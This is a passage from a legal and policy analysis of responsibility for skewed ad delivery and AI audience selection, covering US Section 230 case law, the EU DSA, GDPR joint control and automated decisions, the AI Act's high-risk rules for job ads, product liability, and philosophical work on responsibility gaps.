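Neither equality body can fine Meta. A claimant who wants damages or an enforceable order must go to court, where these findings would be evidence but would not bind the judge.

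### Is delivery the platform's own conduct?

In the United States, a platform can try to have such a case dismissed before a court considers discrimination. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The employer provides the job ad, so Facebook can argue that any complaint about the ad treats Facebook as its publisher. Claimants answer that they object to what Facebook did with the ad.

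*Liapes v. Facebook* is the leading ruling on ads in favor of claimants. Samantha Liapes, aged 48, wanted to see life insurance ads and alleged that Facebook had not shown them to her because of her age and sex. She alleged that Facebook required advertisers to choose ages and genders and that its delivery algorithm also used these traits. In 2023 a California appeals court allowed her case to proceed. It reasoned that, if her allegations were true, Facebook was helping to develop the unlawful part of the ads and Section 230 did not protect it. The state law she relied on requires intentional discrimination, and the court found her allegation that Facebook knowingly used the traits sufficient at that stage.

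The ruling only allowed the claim to go forward. It also treated targeting and delivery together, so it gives less guidance on cases where an advertiser targeted all adults but the platform showed the ad to men.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned only recommendations. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, died after trying a dangerous stunt from videos TikTok had recommended to her. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok, because the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. The court drew on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had recently described curating feeds as expressive activity that the First Amendment can protect.

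Other courts disagree. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that matching content with users is part of publishing it. The appeals court in Richmond took a similar view in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), in which the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the killer. In July 2025 a New York state appeals court rejected claims over the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting in *Patterson v. Meta*. It added that the platforms would win even if recommendations counted as their own speech, because the First Amendment would protect them. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023).

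Discrimination claims over ads differ from these cases, in which victims' families objected to harmful posts that other people had written. Liapes wanted to see the insurance ads. Her injury came entirely from the choice of audience, which makes it easier to say that she was suing over Facebook's own conduct. But Facebook has a serious answer in *Force*, because publishers also choose who receives a message.

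The First Amendment is also a weaker defence for job ads than for ordinary posts. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld an order that barred a newspaper from placing job ads in separate columns for men and women. The newspaper was arranging other people's ads, and the Court refused to protect that arrangement when it helped employers discriminate illegally. But the employers had asked for the columns, so the case doesn't settle whether the First Amendment protects a platform that chooses on its own who sees an ad.

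Claimants have since had more success attacking a platform's design. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies' accountability* explains how cases in New Mexico and Los Angeles got past Section 230. The New Mexico case concerned Instagram's algorithms, which allegedly recommended would-be abusers' accounts to children, and the Los Angeles case concerned features such as infinite scroll. A claimant could likewise argue that an ad auction favouring men is defectively designed.

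But winning such cases may not change the algorithm. In August 2026 Meta settled with US states over harm to young users and agreed to daily time limits, night-time restrictions and independent audits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, said the settlement left the algorithmic feed "largely untouched".

### Europe's hosting exemption

EU law also protects platforms, but less broadly. Under the hosting exemption, now in Article 6 of the DSA, a service is not liable for illegal content it stores for a user if it doesn't know about the content or removes it promptly after finding out. A service loses the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it.

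The Court of Justice has developed this test in cases about advertising and marketplaces. In the 2010 AdWords case, it held that Google could use the exemption if its role was neutral, meaning "merely technical, automatic and passive". Charging for ads and matching them to search terms did not by themselves make Google's role active. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court held that a marketplace plays an active role if it optimises the presentation of sellers' offers or promotes them. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), it held that YouTube's automatic recommendations were not enough to show that the company knew of specific illegal videos.

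An optimiser falls somewhere between these cases. It promotes ads much as eBay promoted offers, and it analyses their content to do so. But it does this automatically for millions of ads, and YouTube kept its exemption despite its automatic recommendations. Whether the exemption applies matters most for scam ads, because their content is illegal and the system may find the people most likely to fall for them.

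The DSA's exemption from liability for other people's information is probably irrelevant to a skewed job ad. The employer asked the platform to store a lawful ad, so any breach of the law would lie in the platform's own decision to show it mostly to men. Meta could point out that the DSA defines illegal content to include information that is unlawful "in relation to an activity", but the activity here would be Meta's own.

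### Who decides how the data are used

Data protection law more readily holds two parties responsible for the same processing, as joint controllers. The Court of Justice has interpreted joint control broadly in three cases.

*Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) involved a German training company with a Facebook page. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company anonymous statistics. The company never saw the personal data, but it could define the target audience and choose which statistics it received. The Court held that this made it a joint controller with Facebook, but that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, since they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

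In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, because it had caused both and benefited from the publicity, but it was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court held that the operator of a Romanian classifieds site was a joint controller with an anonymous advertiser. The advertiser had posted an ad that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photos and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court treated the operator as a controller because its terms allowed it to use the ads for its own commercial purposes, and because it had helped to set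 how they were disseminated, including their audience, presentation and duration.

Before publishing an ad that contains sensitive data, a site that hosts other people's ads must check whether the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. The hosting exemption did not excuse the operator from its GDPR duties, so platforms can no longer rely on a defence they had used widely.

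*Russmedia* concerned the data in the ad, whereas skewed delivery depends on data about its viewers. The reasoning still applies, because Facebook does much more to set the parameters of dissemination than a classifieds site does, making a separate prediction for each viewer. Facebook's role as a controller for delivery is not disputed, but it is less clear whether the employer is a controller too.

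Suppose the employer in the job ad example puts Facebook's tracking pixel on its careers page and sets applications as its goal. Under *Fashion ID*, the employer is a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook. *Wirtschaftsakademie* suggests that the employer also shares control of delivery, because it chose the purpose of the processing and its goal determines what the model predicts. Facebook would reply that the employer had no say in how the model used the data once they arrived, which is the limit in *Fashion ID*.

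The EDPB's guidelines on targeting social media users treat the advertiser and platform as joint controllers when they select the criteria, show the ad and report the results, but not when the platform builds profiles beforehand. An employer would therefore be jointly responsible for showing a job ad, though it may bear a smaller share of the responsibility for a prediction it could not inspect.

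### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR could also apply to ad delivery. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and specific laws.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the borrower's legal protection, because SCHUFA would have no duties under Article 22 and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

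The estimated action rate in an ad auction plays a role similar to the credit score in *SCHUFA*. The comparison adds little on Facebook, where the same company calculates the estimate and runs the auction, so it could not blame anyone else for the decision. It matters more on other websites. If a data company sells a score for how likely people are to miss payments, and a lender's bidding software follows that score closely, *SCHUFA* suggests that the data company may be making the decision.

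The main obstacle is the requirement of a significant effect. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that personalised ads often don't have one but can, for example when someone in financial difficulty regularly sees ads for high-interest loans. The guidelines also count decisions that deny people a job opportunity as significant. A woman who isn't shown one job ad has only lost a chance to hear about a job, and a court would probably find that too slight. She would have a better case if the system steered ads for well-paid jobs away from her for months.

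If Article 22 did apply, she could also ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that a company must explain, in an understandable way, the procedure and principles it actually used to reach an automated decision. But she would only think to ask if she knew the ads existed.

### Can the platform blame the advertiser's goal?

These legal tests don't settle the factual question of who caused a skewed audience. In the 2021 job audit, most of the skew persisted when the goal was reach rather than conversions, so Imana and colleagues held Facebook responsible. If the skew had appeared only when the goal was conversions, Facebook could have said it had just done what the employer asked.

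Employers, however, choose the goal, and both that audit and Meta's own tests found that audiences differed more when advertisers asked for conversions. An employer that asks for the cheapest applications has some responsibility for the resulting audience.

Facebook cannot blame rival bidders for the results under the reach goal, because paired ads face the same competition. It could cite evidence that the differences almost vanish under very tight settings, but hardly any advertisers in Meta's data used those settings, so few real employers could be expected to find them.

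The argument from the goal therefore shows that the platform contributes to the skew, but it doesn't relieve the advertiser of responsibility. The platform also writes the list of goals. Advertisers can choose reach or applications, but the standard list has no option for equal numbers of applications from men and women. According to Meta, the special category for job ads sets gender to "all", so an employer on Facebook can't split its budget between men and women either. The rule prevents employers from excluding women and also from paying extra to reach them, so only Meta can correct the balance directly.

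Facebook reports the gender of the people an ad has reached, so an employer can see after a few days that, for example, 90% are men. It can then change the ad's picture or the campaign's goal, or advertise elsewhere as well. The case against an employer that saw the figures and did nothing is much stronger than the case against one that had only just started its campaign.

### What an advertiser still answers for

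Advertisers remain responsible for the audiences they select, even when the platform provides the targeting options. In 2019 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers had broken the law by excluding women, older workers or both from their job ads on Facebook.

Employers may also be held responsible for mistakes others make on their behalf. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2004 that an employer is generally responsible for a job notice that isn't gender-neutral, even if the public employment agency caused the error. A claimant could argue by analogy that an employer is responsible for an audience it paid a platform to find. The analogy is imperfect because an employer can read a published notice but cannot see the auctions that determine who sees its ad.

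Under the GDPR, joint controllers can each be liable to an injured person for all of the damage, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares. An employer can avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. A Facebook user could therefore sue a local employer instead of Meta, although the employer knows far less about what happened.

The table applies these rules to the job ad. The entries on delivery are predictions, since no court has decided such a case in full.

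| Why few women saw the ad | What the employer answers for | What the platform answers for |
|---|---|---|
| The employer excluded women | Direct discrimination | Offering the option and showing the ad |
| The employer chose people similar to its mostly male engineers | The choice of source list, and probably indirect discrimination | How it measured similarity |
| The employer wanted applications, and the platform predicted more from men | The goal, particularly once it had seen the figures | The prediction and the failure to correct it |
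| The employer wanted reach, and women cost more | Little, unless it ignored the figures | The auction rules and the failure to correct the result |

The person left out must also be able to bring a claim. In *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto* (2025), a woman sued property companies for using Facebook's tools to keep housing ads from older people. The appeals court in Richmond dismissed the case because she had not shown that the practice had harmed her personally. EU law is more open to such claims. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice held that an employer that publicly said it would not hire immigrants had discriminated even though no rejected applicant had come forward. The Dutch complaint against Meta, brought by organisations, also succeeded even though no woman had named a job she missed.

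## Which rules already bind AI systems that decide who sees what?

Several EU laws already apply to AI systems that choose an audience, even without an advertiser's list or an auction. Which law applies depends mostly on what kind of service runs the system and whether anybody paid for the message. For example, a social feed, a chat assistant, an employer's recruiting software and an email agent could all fail to tell the same woman about a job, but the companies behind them would have different duties towards her.

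### A feed that ranks unpaid posts

The DSA's bans on profiling for ads don't apply to unpaid posts. If a video app knows that a user is 15 and picks her next clip by estimating how long she will watch, it breaks Article 28(2) only if somebody paid it to promote the clip.

The DSA's recommender rules still cover the unpaid clip, as do its risk duties if the app is very large. Article 28(1) also requires platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's 2025 draft, *Article 28 DSA Guidelines for Public Consultation*, lists recommender systems among the things a platform can change to do so. All these duties fall on the app, and the person who posted the clip has none about who sees it.

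The GDPR also requires a legal basis for personalising the feed. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* reports that OpenAI's June 2026 policy for Europe based recommendations in Sora, its video generator, on the contract with the user and on OpenAI's "legitimate interests", which users can object to. The contract is a doubtful basis for a feed, because in the Bundeskartellamt case the Court of Justice doubted that a social network needs to personalise content to serve its users. If the data reveal a sensitive trait, neither basis is enough, and the company needs explicit consent or another of the GDPR's exceptions.

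Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, requires companies whose systems generate video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The mark has no effect on who sees the video.

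Such videos may also fall outside the DSA's recommender rules, which apply to online platforms. A service is an online platform only if it spreads information at its users' request. Someone who posts a clip generated from their own prompt has made such a request. But if a company's own model makes every clip and its software decides who sees each one, no user has asked it to publish anything, and the company looks more like a broadcaster. A feed that mixed users' clips with the company's own would probably still count as a platform.

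The AI Act does not fill this gap, because its list of high-risk uses does not include social media feeds. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final law left them out. If a user shares a job vacancy in an unpaid post and the feed shows it mostly to men, outsiders have even less evidence than they would for a paid job ad, because the post does not appear in any ad library.

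### A chat assistant that carries ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced their arrival in 31 European countries in late August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Only people on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, see them. Ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)), which is small compared with Meta's.

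Google is moving the same way. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported in October that ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search, were spreading from the United States to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada. In the United States, they could now also appear after follow-up questions. The evidence for Google's separate Gemini app is only a Google DeepMind job advertisement. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported in December that it pointed to ads based on users' conversations.

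ChatGPT's ads involve both targeting and delivery. Advertisers can choose locations, upload custom audiences and ask OpenAI to optimise for conversions, and OpenAI then picks which ad to show. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes matching ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads, and showing the most relevant ad first if several fit.

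In Europe, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives people who don't pay for an ad-free plan three options:

- **Personalised ads**, which need the user's consent and can draw on past chats, the ads the user has seen and information from advertisers.
- **Generic ads**, which use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device.
- **No ads**, with tighter limits on use.

When ads launched in Europe, ChatGPT chose them based on the current conversation, not past chats or memories, according to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026). The policy already allows the use of past chats wherever personalisation is available and switched on.

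OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for the generic ads. These ads differ from a shoe ad next to an article on marathons because they are based on the user's own words, not on a page that is the same for every reader. If a woman asks ChatGPT to plan a Passover dinner for eight, her request can reveal her religion as easily as a history of visits to kosher recipe pages. OpenAI gives recipes as an example of a topic that may lead to ads for groceries. Choosing her ad from that request arguably evaluates her interests, which would make it profiling. Legitimate interests are also not among the GDPR's exceptions for sensitive data.

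OpenAI's approach is to keep ads away from sensitive topics "like health, mental health or politics". This helps when the topic is clear, but a chat about a Passover menu involves both food and religion, so whether ads are kept out depends on how OpenAI's software classifies the chat.

#### What the designation covers

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The announcement included no other chat assistant. AI Mode is part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023, so Google's existing duties should cover it wherever it runs in the EU. The Gemini app is a separate product from Google Search.

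OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. By then it must include its ad system in its risk assessment and publish an ad library (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Vetted researchers will be able to request its data. The assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, because that affects which publishers its users see. AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

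The designation doesn't trigger the profiling bans, however, because Articles 26 and 28 apply only to online platforms. The DSA therefore doesn't require a service that is only a search engine to tell each user why an ad appeared, and doesn't stop it from choosing ads by profiling minors or using sensitive data. The GDPR still restricts both practices.

ChatGPT may also be an online platform. Its private answers to individual users do not spread information to the public, but OpenAI also stores ads for advertisers and shows them to large numbers of people. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius count ad networks as online platforms for the same reason, and their argument is stronger for ChatGPT because the ads appear in OpenAI's own app. If a court accepts this argument, both bans apply now rather than from January.

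OpenAI's own rules currently prevent some of the advertising that the bans cover. OpenAI shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be minors, which is a wider rule than the DSA's test of reasonable certainty. But it adopted the rule for its test period and can change it.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI counted 159.1 million people in the EU who use the search function, but many conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine read the decision as not separating ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. On a narrower reading, ads next to conversations without a web search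 might be missing from the ad library.

### An employer's tool that places job ads

The AI Act explicitly names one kind of audience selection in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. Point 4(a) covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements". The Act divides the duties for such a system between the provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. If a retailer buys software that decides who sees its vacancies, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

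| Matter | The software company (provider) | The retailer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Monitor the system and stop using it if it appears to create such a risk |
| Data | Check training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can supervise it | Give that job to competent staff |
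| Records | Write technical documentation and build in logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Information | Supply instructions for use | Follow them, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them |
| Formalities | Assess the system's conformity and register it in an EU database | None, unless it is a public body |

These duties could address the skew in the earlier example of a job ad that reached only men. If the software learned from past applications that men apply more often, the provider would have to look for that bias and reduce it. If the skew arose because women cost more to reach, the training data may contain no bias, and a claimant would have to rely on the provider's general duty to manage risks to fundamental rights. The Act sets no numerical limit on skew.

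The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* by the law firm Cooley. Systems in use before that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to *Employment Spotlight* by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. Ad systems change often, so a large platform may not keep this exemption for long.

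Until then, job applicants must rely on discrimination law and the GDPR. *Discrimination in the automated targeting of job advertising* (Parodi, 2025) examines the GDPR's role when companies use AI to target job ads and an algorithm then optimises their delivery.

#### Does a platform's general optimiser count?

Most employers advertise on Facebook or Google rather than buying special software, and the same optimiser that places their job ads also places ads for shoes and phones. One of the Act's most important open questions for advertising is whether its entry covers that optimiser.

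In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission gives the example of a social media system that analyses browsing patterns and user characteristics, takes criteria such as age and education from advertisers, and finds and prioritises an audience for job ads. The draft classes this system as high-risk because it can affect which candidates learn about a vacancy. The system closely resembles ad delivery on Facebook.

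Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk only if the purpose its provider has defined includes a listed use. The draft makes it difficult for a platform to avoid this classification by arguing that its ad optimiser's purpose is to sell anything. Paul, Weiss notes that a blanket clause against high-risk uses will not help a provider whose documentation or marketing makes those uses foreseeable. Meta has a special category for job ads and publishes instructions for using it, so it could hardly claim that job ads are outside its system's purpose.

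Two other ways to avoid the high-risk classification also seem unavailable. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and predicting who will apply for a job is profiling. Splitting the work among several models wouldn't avoid the classification either, because the draft guidelines call for assessing a combined system as a whole. If the final guidelines keep the example, the optimiser will probably be high-risk when it delivers job ads, although the guidelines will not bind the courts.

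The draft distinguishes high-risk systems from those that merely match requirements, such as a professional qualification or a location. A platform could therefore comply by delivering job ads with a simple matching system, which would end the skew caused by predictions but not the skew caused by prices.

The draft excludes from the entry systems that place ads promoting an employer in general, such as ads about workplace culture or benefits that mention no vacancy, even if the systems optimise placement by engagement. If such a system shows these ads to more men than women, more men may later apply, but its provider has no high-risk duties.

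It is also unclear who the deployer is on Facebook. Meta runs the optimiser itself, so it could be both provider and deployer, with the employer only a customer. Or the employer could be a deployer too, since it starts the campaign and chooses the goal, and it would then have to monitor a system whose logs it cannot see. The Act has no equivalent of joint controllers, and Paul, Weiss expected the Commission to issue separate guidelines on responsibility along the AI value chain.

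An employer can also become a provider. If it sets up a general-purpose model to choose who sees its vacancies, it may have given the model a new purpose. It would then take on the duties in the middle column of the table, including examining a model that somebody else trained.

The 2026 amendments removed one obstacle to finding skew. Providers could already process special-category data to detect and correct bias, and the amendments extended that permission to deployers. Deployers may do this only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they may not pass the data to anyone else. CIPL had asked for clarity on this sort of testing. The permission could let a platform check whether its job ads reach fewer people of one religion, if it knows the religion of enough users.

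### An agent that chooses whom to message

AI agents can now pick recipients and write to them without using a platform's ad system. Businesses can use these agents for marketing, and individuals can have their own, such as the personal agents OpenAI and Meta launched in 2026.

A travel company might give an agent the records of 10,000 past customers and ask for as many bookings as possible from 500 emails. The agent predicts which 500 customers are most likely to book and emails them. The company is a controller under the GDPR because it chose the purpose and supplied the data. It must stop using a customer's data for marketing if that customer objects. If the agent favours people who once ordered halal meals on a flight, the company is probably using data that reveal religion and would need explicit consent.

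The EU's ePrivacy Directive also requires a business to get a person's consent before sending them marketing by email, unless it got the address through a sale, is advertising similar products of its own and has offered an easy way to refuse. In *StWL v eprimo* (2021), the Court of Justice applied this rule to ads that looked like emails in users' inboxes, and held that the system's random choice of recipients made no difference. The travel company is therefore responsible for every message, no matter how its agent chose the recipient.

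These rules protect people from receiving messages. They don't help the 9,500 customers who got no offer unless the agent's selection amounts to discrimination, which those customers have no way of noticing. The DSA doesn't help them either. Email doesn't spread information to the public, so it isn't an online platform, and these customers have no ad label to read or ad library to search. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would help only where sensitive data or minors were involved.

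Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Paul, Weiss reports that, under the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, obviousness depends on what an average consumer would notice, and a notice buried in terms and conditions is unlikely to be enough. The duty clearly covers an agent that answers customers' replies by itself. It fits less well for an agent that only drafts emails for an employee to read and send. In either case, this duty does not extend to explaining why the system chose the recipient.

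Heavier duties will apply to agents that contact people about jobs. Under the Commission's draft, a tool that searches social media and professional sites and gives a recruitment agency a shortlist is high-risk. An agent that also writes to the people on the shortlist does the same work and more. Using one agent to search and another to write would not change the classification, because the draft treats linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as one system. Having a recruiter approve each message would not change it either.

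#### Personal agents

The GDPR does not apply to individuals who use data for purely personal purposes. Someone whose agent emails friends about a birthday party has no duties under it, although the company that supplies the agent still does. The Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly, and in *Ryneš* (2014) it refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A job-seeker whose agent collects details about fifty managers and writes to each one may also be a controller, with legal duties that few individuals know about.

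Personal agents also involve people who never signed up. According to OpenAI's privacy policy, if users connect their device contacts, the company uploads details from their address books, checks which contacts use its services, and tells users if others join later. Those details could help an agent decide whom to write to. The contacts can ask OpenAI to erase their data if they know the company has it.

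### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

One prohibition in the AI Act can apply to all four kinds of system. Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since February 2025 and binds both suppliers and users of a system. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, the changes kept this prohibition and added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images made without consent to the same article. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

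The ban covers systems that have this effect even if it was not their objective, so a regulator need not prove intent. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in a desperate financial situation. An optimiser that learned the same pattern on its own could also break the ban, and the company would have known about the likely harm only if it had looked for it.

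The thresholds are high, however. An ad for expensive credit that slightly raises the number of indebted people who borrow may not materially distort anyone's behaviour. Under the same guidelines, temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness are covered situations, but loneliness is not, because anyone may experience it. Article 5(1)(b) also concerns people whom a system reaches and harms, so it does not address the different kind of harm suffered by a woman who never hears about a job.

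### Why product liability covers little of this

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for damage from a defect even if they were not careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Both powers would help a person who cannot see how an ad system or a feed works.

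But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work. Its recitals exclude pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination as grounds for a claim on their own. The directive therefore doesn't cover a missed job, a loan on worse terms or money lost to a scam ad, even if the system that chose the audience was defective.

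A teenager who develops a diagnosed eating disorder after a feed has shown her months of extreme dieting videos might still have a claim against the company that makes the app. She would have to show that the ranking software was defective, because the directive does not treat the videos themselves as products.

The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault. It could have helped with discrimination and other losses that product liability doesn't cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's rules of proof and on the shift in the burden of proof under EU discrimination law.

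## Should responsibility for those systems be divided in the same way?

In advertising, each party is broadly responsible for the choice it makes. The same rule is a sensible starting point for other AI systems that select an audience, but there is nothing to divide when one company makes every choice, and perhaps no company is responsible for the result when three or more each make a small choice.

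### What the division needs

An advertiser is responsible for excluding women from a job ad, and a platform is responsible for showing the ad mostly to men when the advertiser left it open to everyone. Even this division is not perfectly clear, because targeting runs on the platform's tools, and Ali and colleagues described advertisers as only "nominally" in control of it.

Dividing responsibility this way works only if outsiders can tell the advertiser's choices from the platform's. Auditors do this on Facebook with paired ads. It is harder when the advertiser chooses only a goal and the platform chooses everything else.

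Responsibility for choosing the audience in a company's own feed falls on one party, the platform. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) assigns the AI Act's roles to the companies behind 1,901 AI incidents, and it classes a platform that ranks posts as the deployer of its ranking system. The platform is usually also the provider, because it built the system. People who post are responsible for their content, but they don't choose its audience. Users influence their feeds, but lingering over one diet video isn't a request for months of them.

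An AI agent fits the advertising pattern better. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) say that only the human user chooses the goal, while the agent is left to choose the means. An employer does much the same when it gives Facebook a goal for an ad but doesn't specify an audience. But one company may have trained the agent's model, another may have adapted it, and a third may be using it.

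### Three defensible choices, one all-male audience

Suppose a software company sells a retailer a tool that messages people about the retailer's vacancies. The software company built the tool on a third company's general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task. There are 10,000 suitable candidates, half of them women. The model predicts each candidate's chance of applying, and for simplicity it predicts 0.50% for every man and 0.45% for every woman. The tool messages the candidates with the highest predicted chance first, so when the retailer pays for 1,000 messages, all of them go to men.

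Changing any one of these choices would have prevented this outcome. If the model had scored men and women equally, or the tool had picked candidates at random, about 500 women would have got a message. If the retailer had paid for 10,000 messages, every woman would have got one. Yet each company can defend its choice. The scores differ by a twentieth of a percentage point, customers want the most likely applicants first, and small budgets are normal.

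Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computers in 1996 and revisited it with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). She described three other barriers to accountability: developers dismiss faults as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer, and software companies use their terms of service to disclaim liability. All three can arise when software chooses an audience. A company can call a skewed audience a glitch or say that the algorithm decided, and Meta's terms already make advertisers responsible for changes its AI makes to their ads.

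Some philosophers think learning machines make the problem worse. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this view fatalism and point out that bureaucracies and companies created similar gaps long before machine learning. They distinguish the gap in blame from three others: people may be unable to explain their own decisions, citizens may get no explanation from public bodies, and engineers or managers may not see preventing harm as their job.

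Matthias's argument applies more to whether one person sees an ad than to the overall pattern of who sees which ads. No one at Facebook could predict whether a particular woman would see a particular job ad. But auditors have been publishing evidence of skew in who sees job ads since 2019, so a company that runs an optimiser for job ads can foresee that some of them will reach mostly men.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there is too much responsibility rather than too little. In Kiener's main example, a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but owes the parents an explanation and would wrong them by walking away. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. On this view, each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people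 become involved.

On this view, the retailer and the software company both owe the women an explanation, since both should guard against discrimination in hiring. The model company also helped cause the result, but it is less clear that a company selling a general-purpose model has an obligation concerning job messages. The law could create one. Kiener accepts that having so many responsible people is hard to deal with in practice. Even explanations from all three companies would not get the job message to the women.

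Da Silva (2024) argues in *Responsibility Gaps* that explanations may not close a responsibility gap if people need redress. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI gap is the old problem of many hands or of collective agency. That fits the retailer's tool, because it would still be unclear who was responsible if three human clerks had made the same choices.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) offers the most useful proposal for people writing rules. It replaces the responsibility gap with two problems, difficulty in finding out who is to blame and control that lies in the wrong place. The skewed delivery of job ads on Facebook involves both. Better records could show whether predictions or prices kept women out of the audience, but Meta's rules would still prevent an employer from paying extra to reach them.

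### Four grounds for responsibility

There are at least four reasons to hold a party responsible for an audience: it set the objective, it can measure who was reached, it can change the system, or it profits. The table shows how they apply to the four systems whose legal positions differ most.

| System | Sets the objective | Can measure the audience | Can change the system | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
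| Feed of unpaid posts | The app | The app | The app | Mainly the app |
| Chat assistant with ads | The advertiser, within the assistant company's options | The assistant company | The assistant company | Both |
| Job-ad tool | The retailer, through the software company's design | The software company, across all its customers | The software company, and the model company for its model | All three |
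| Marketing agent | The travel company | The travel company, from its customer records | The travel company for instructions, the supplier for the model | Both |

For the feed, all four grounds point to the same company. For the assistant, the objective points partly to the advertiser, but only the assistant company can see who got the ad or change how it chooses. The agent's case is nearly the reverse, because the travel company set the goal and can count the people the agent emailed, but can't retrain the model that chose them. For the job-ad tool, the grounds are divided among three parties.

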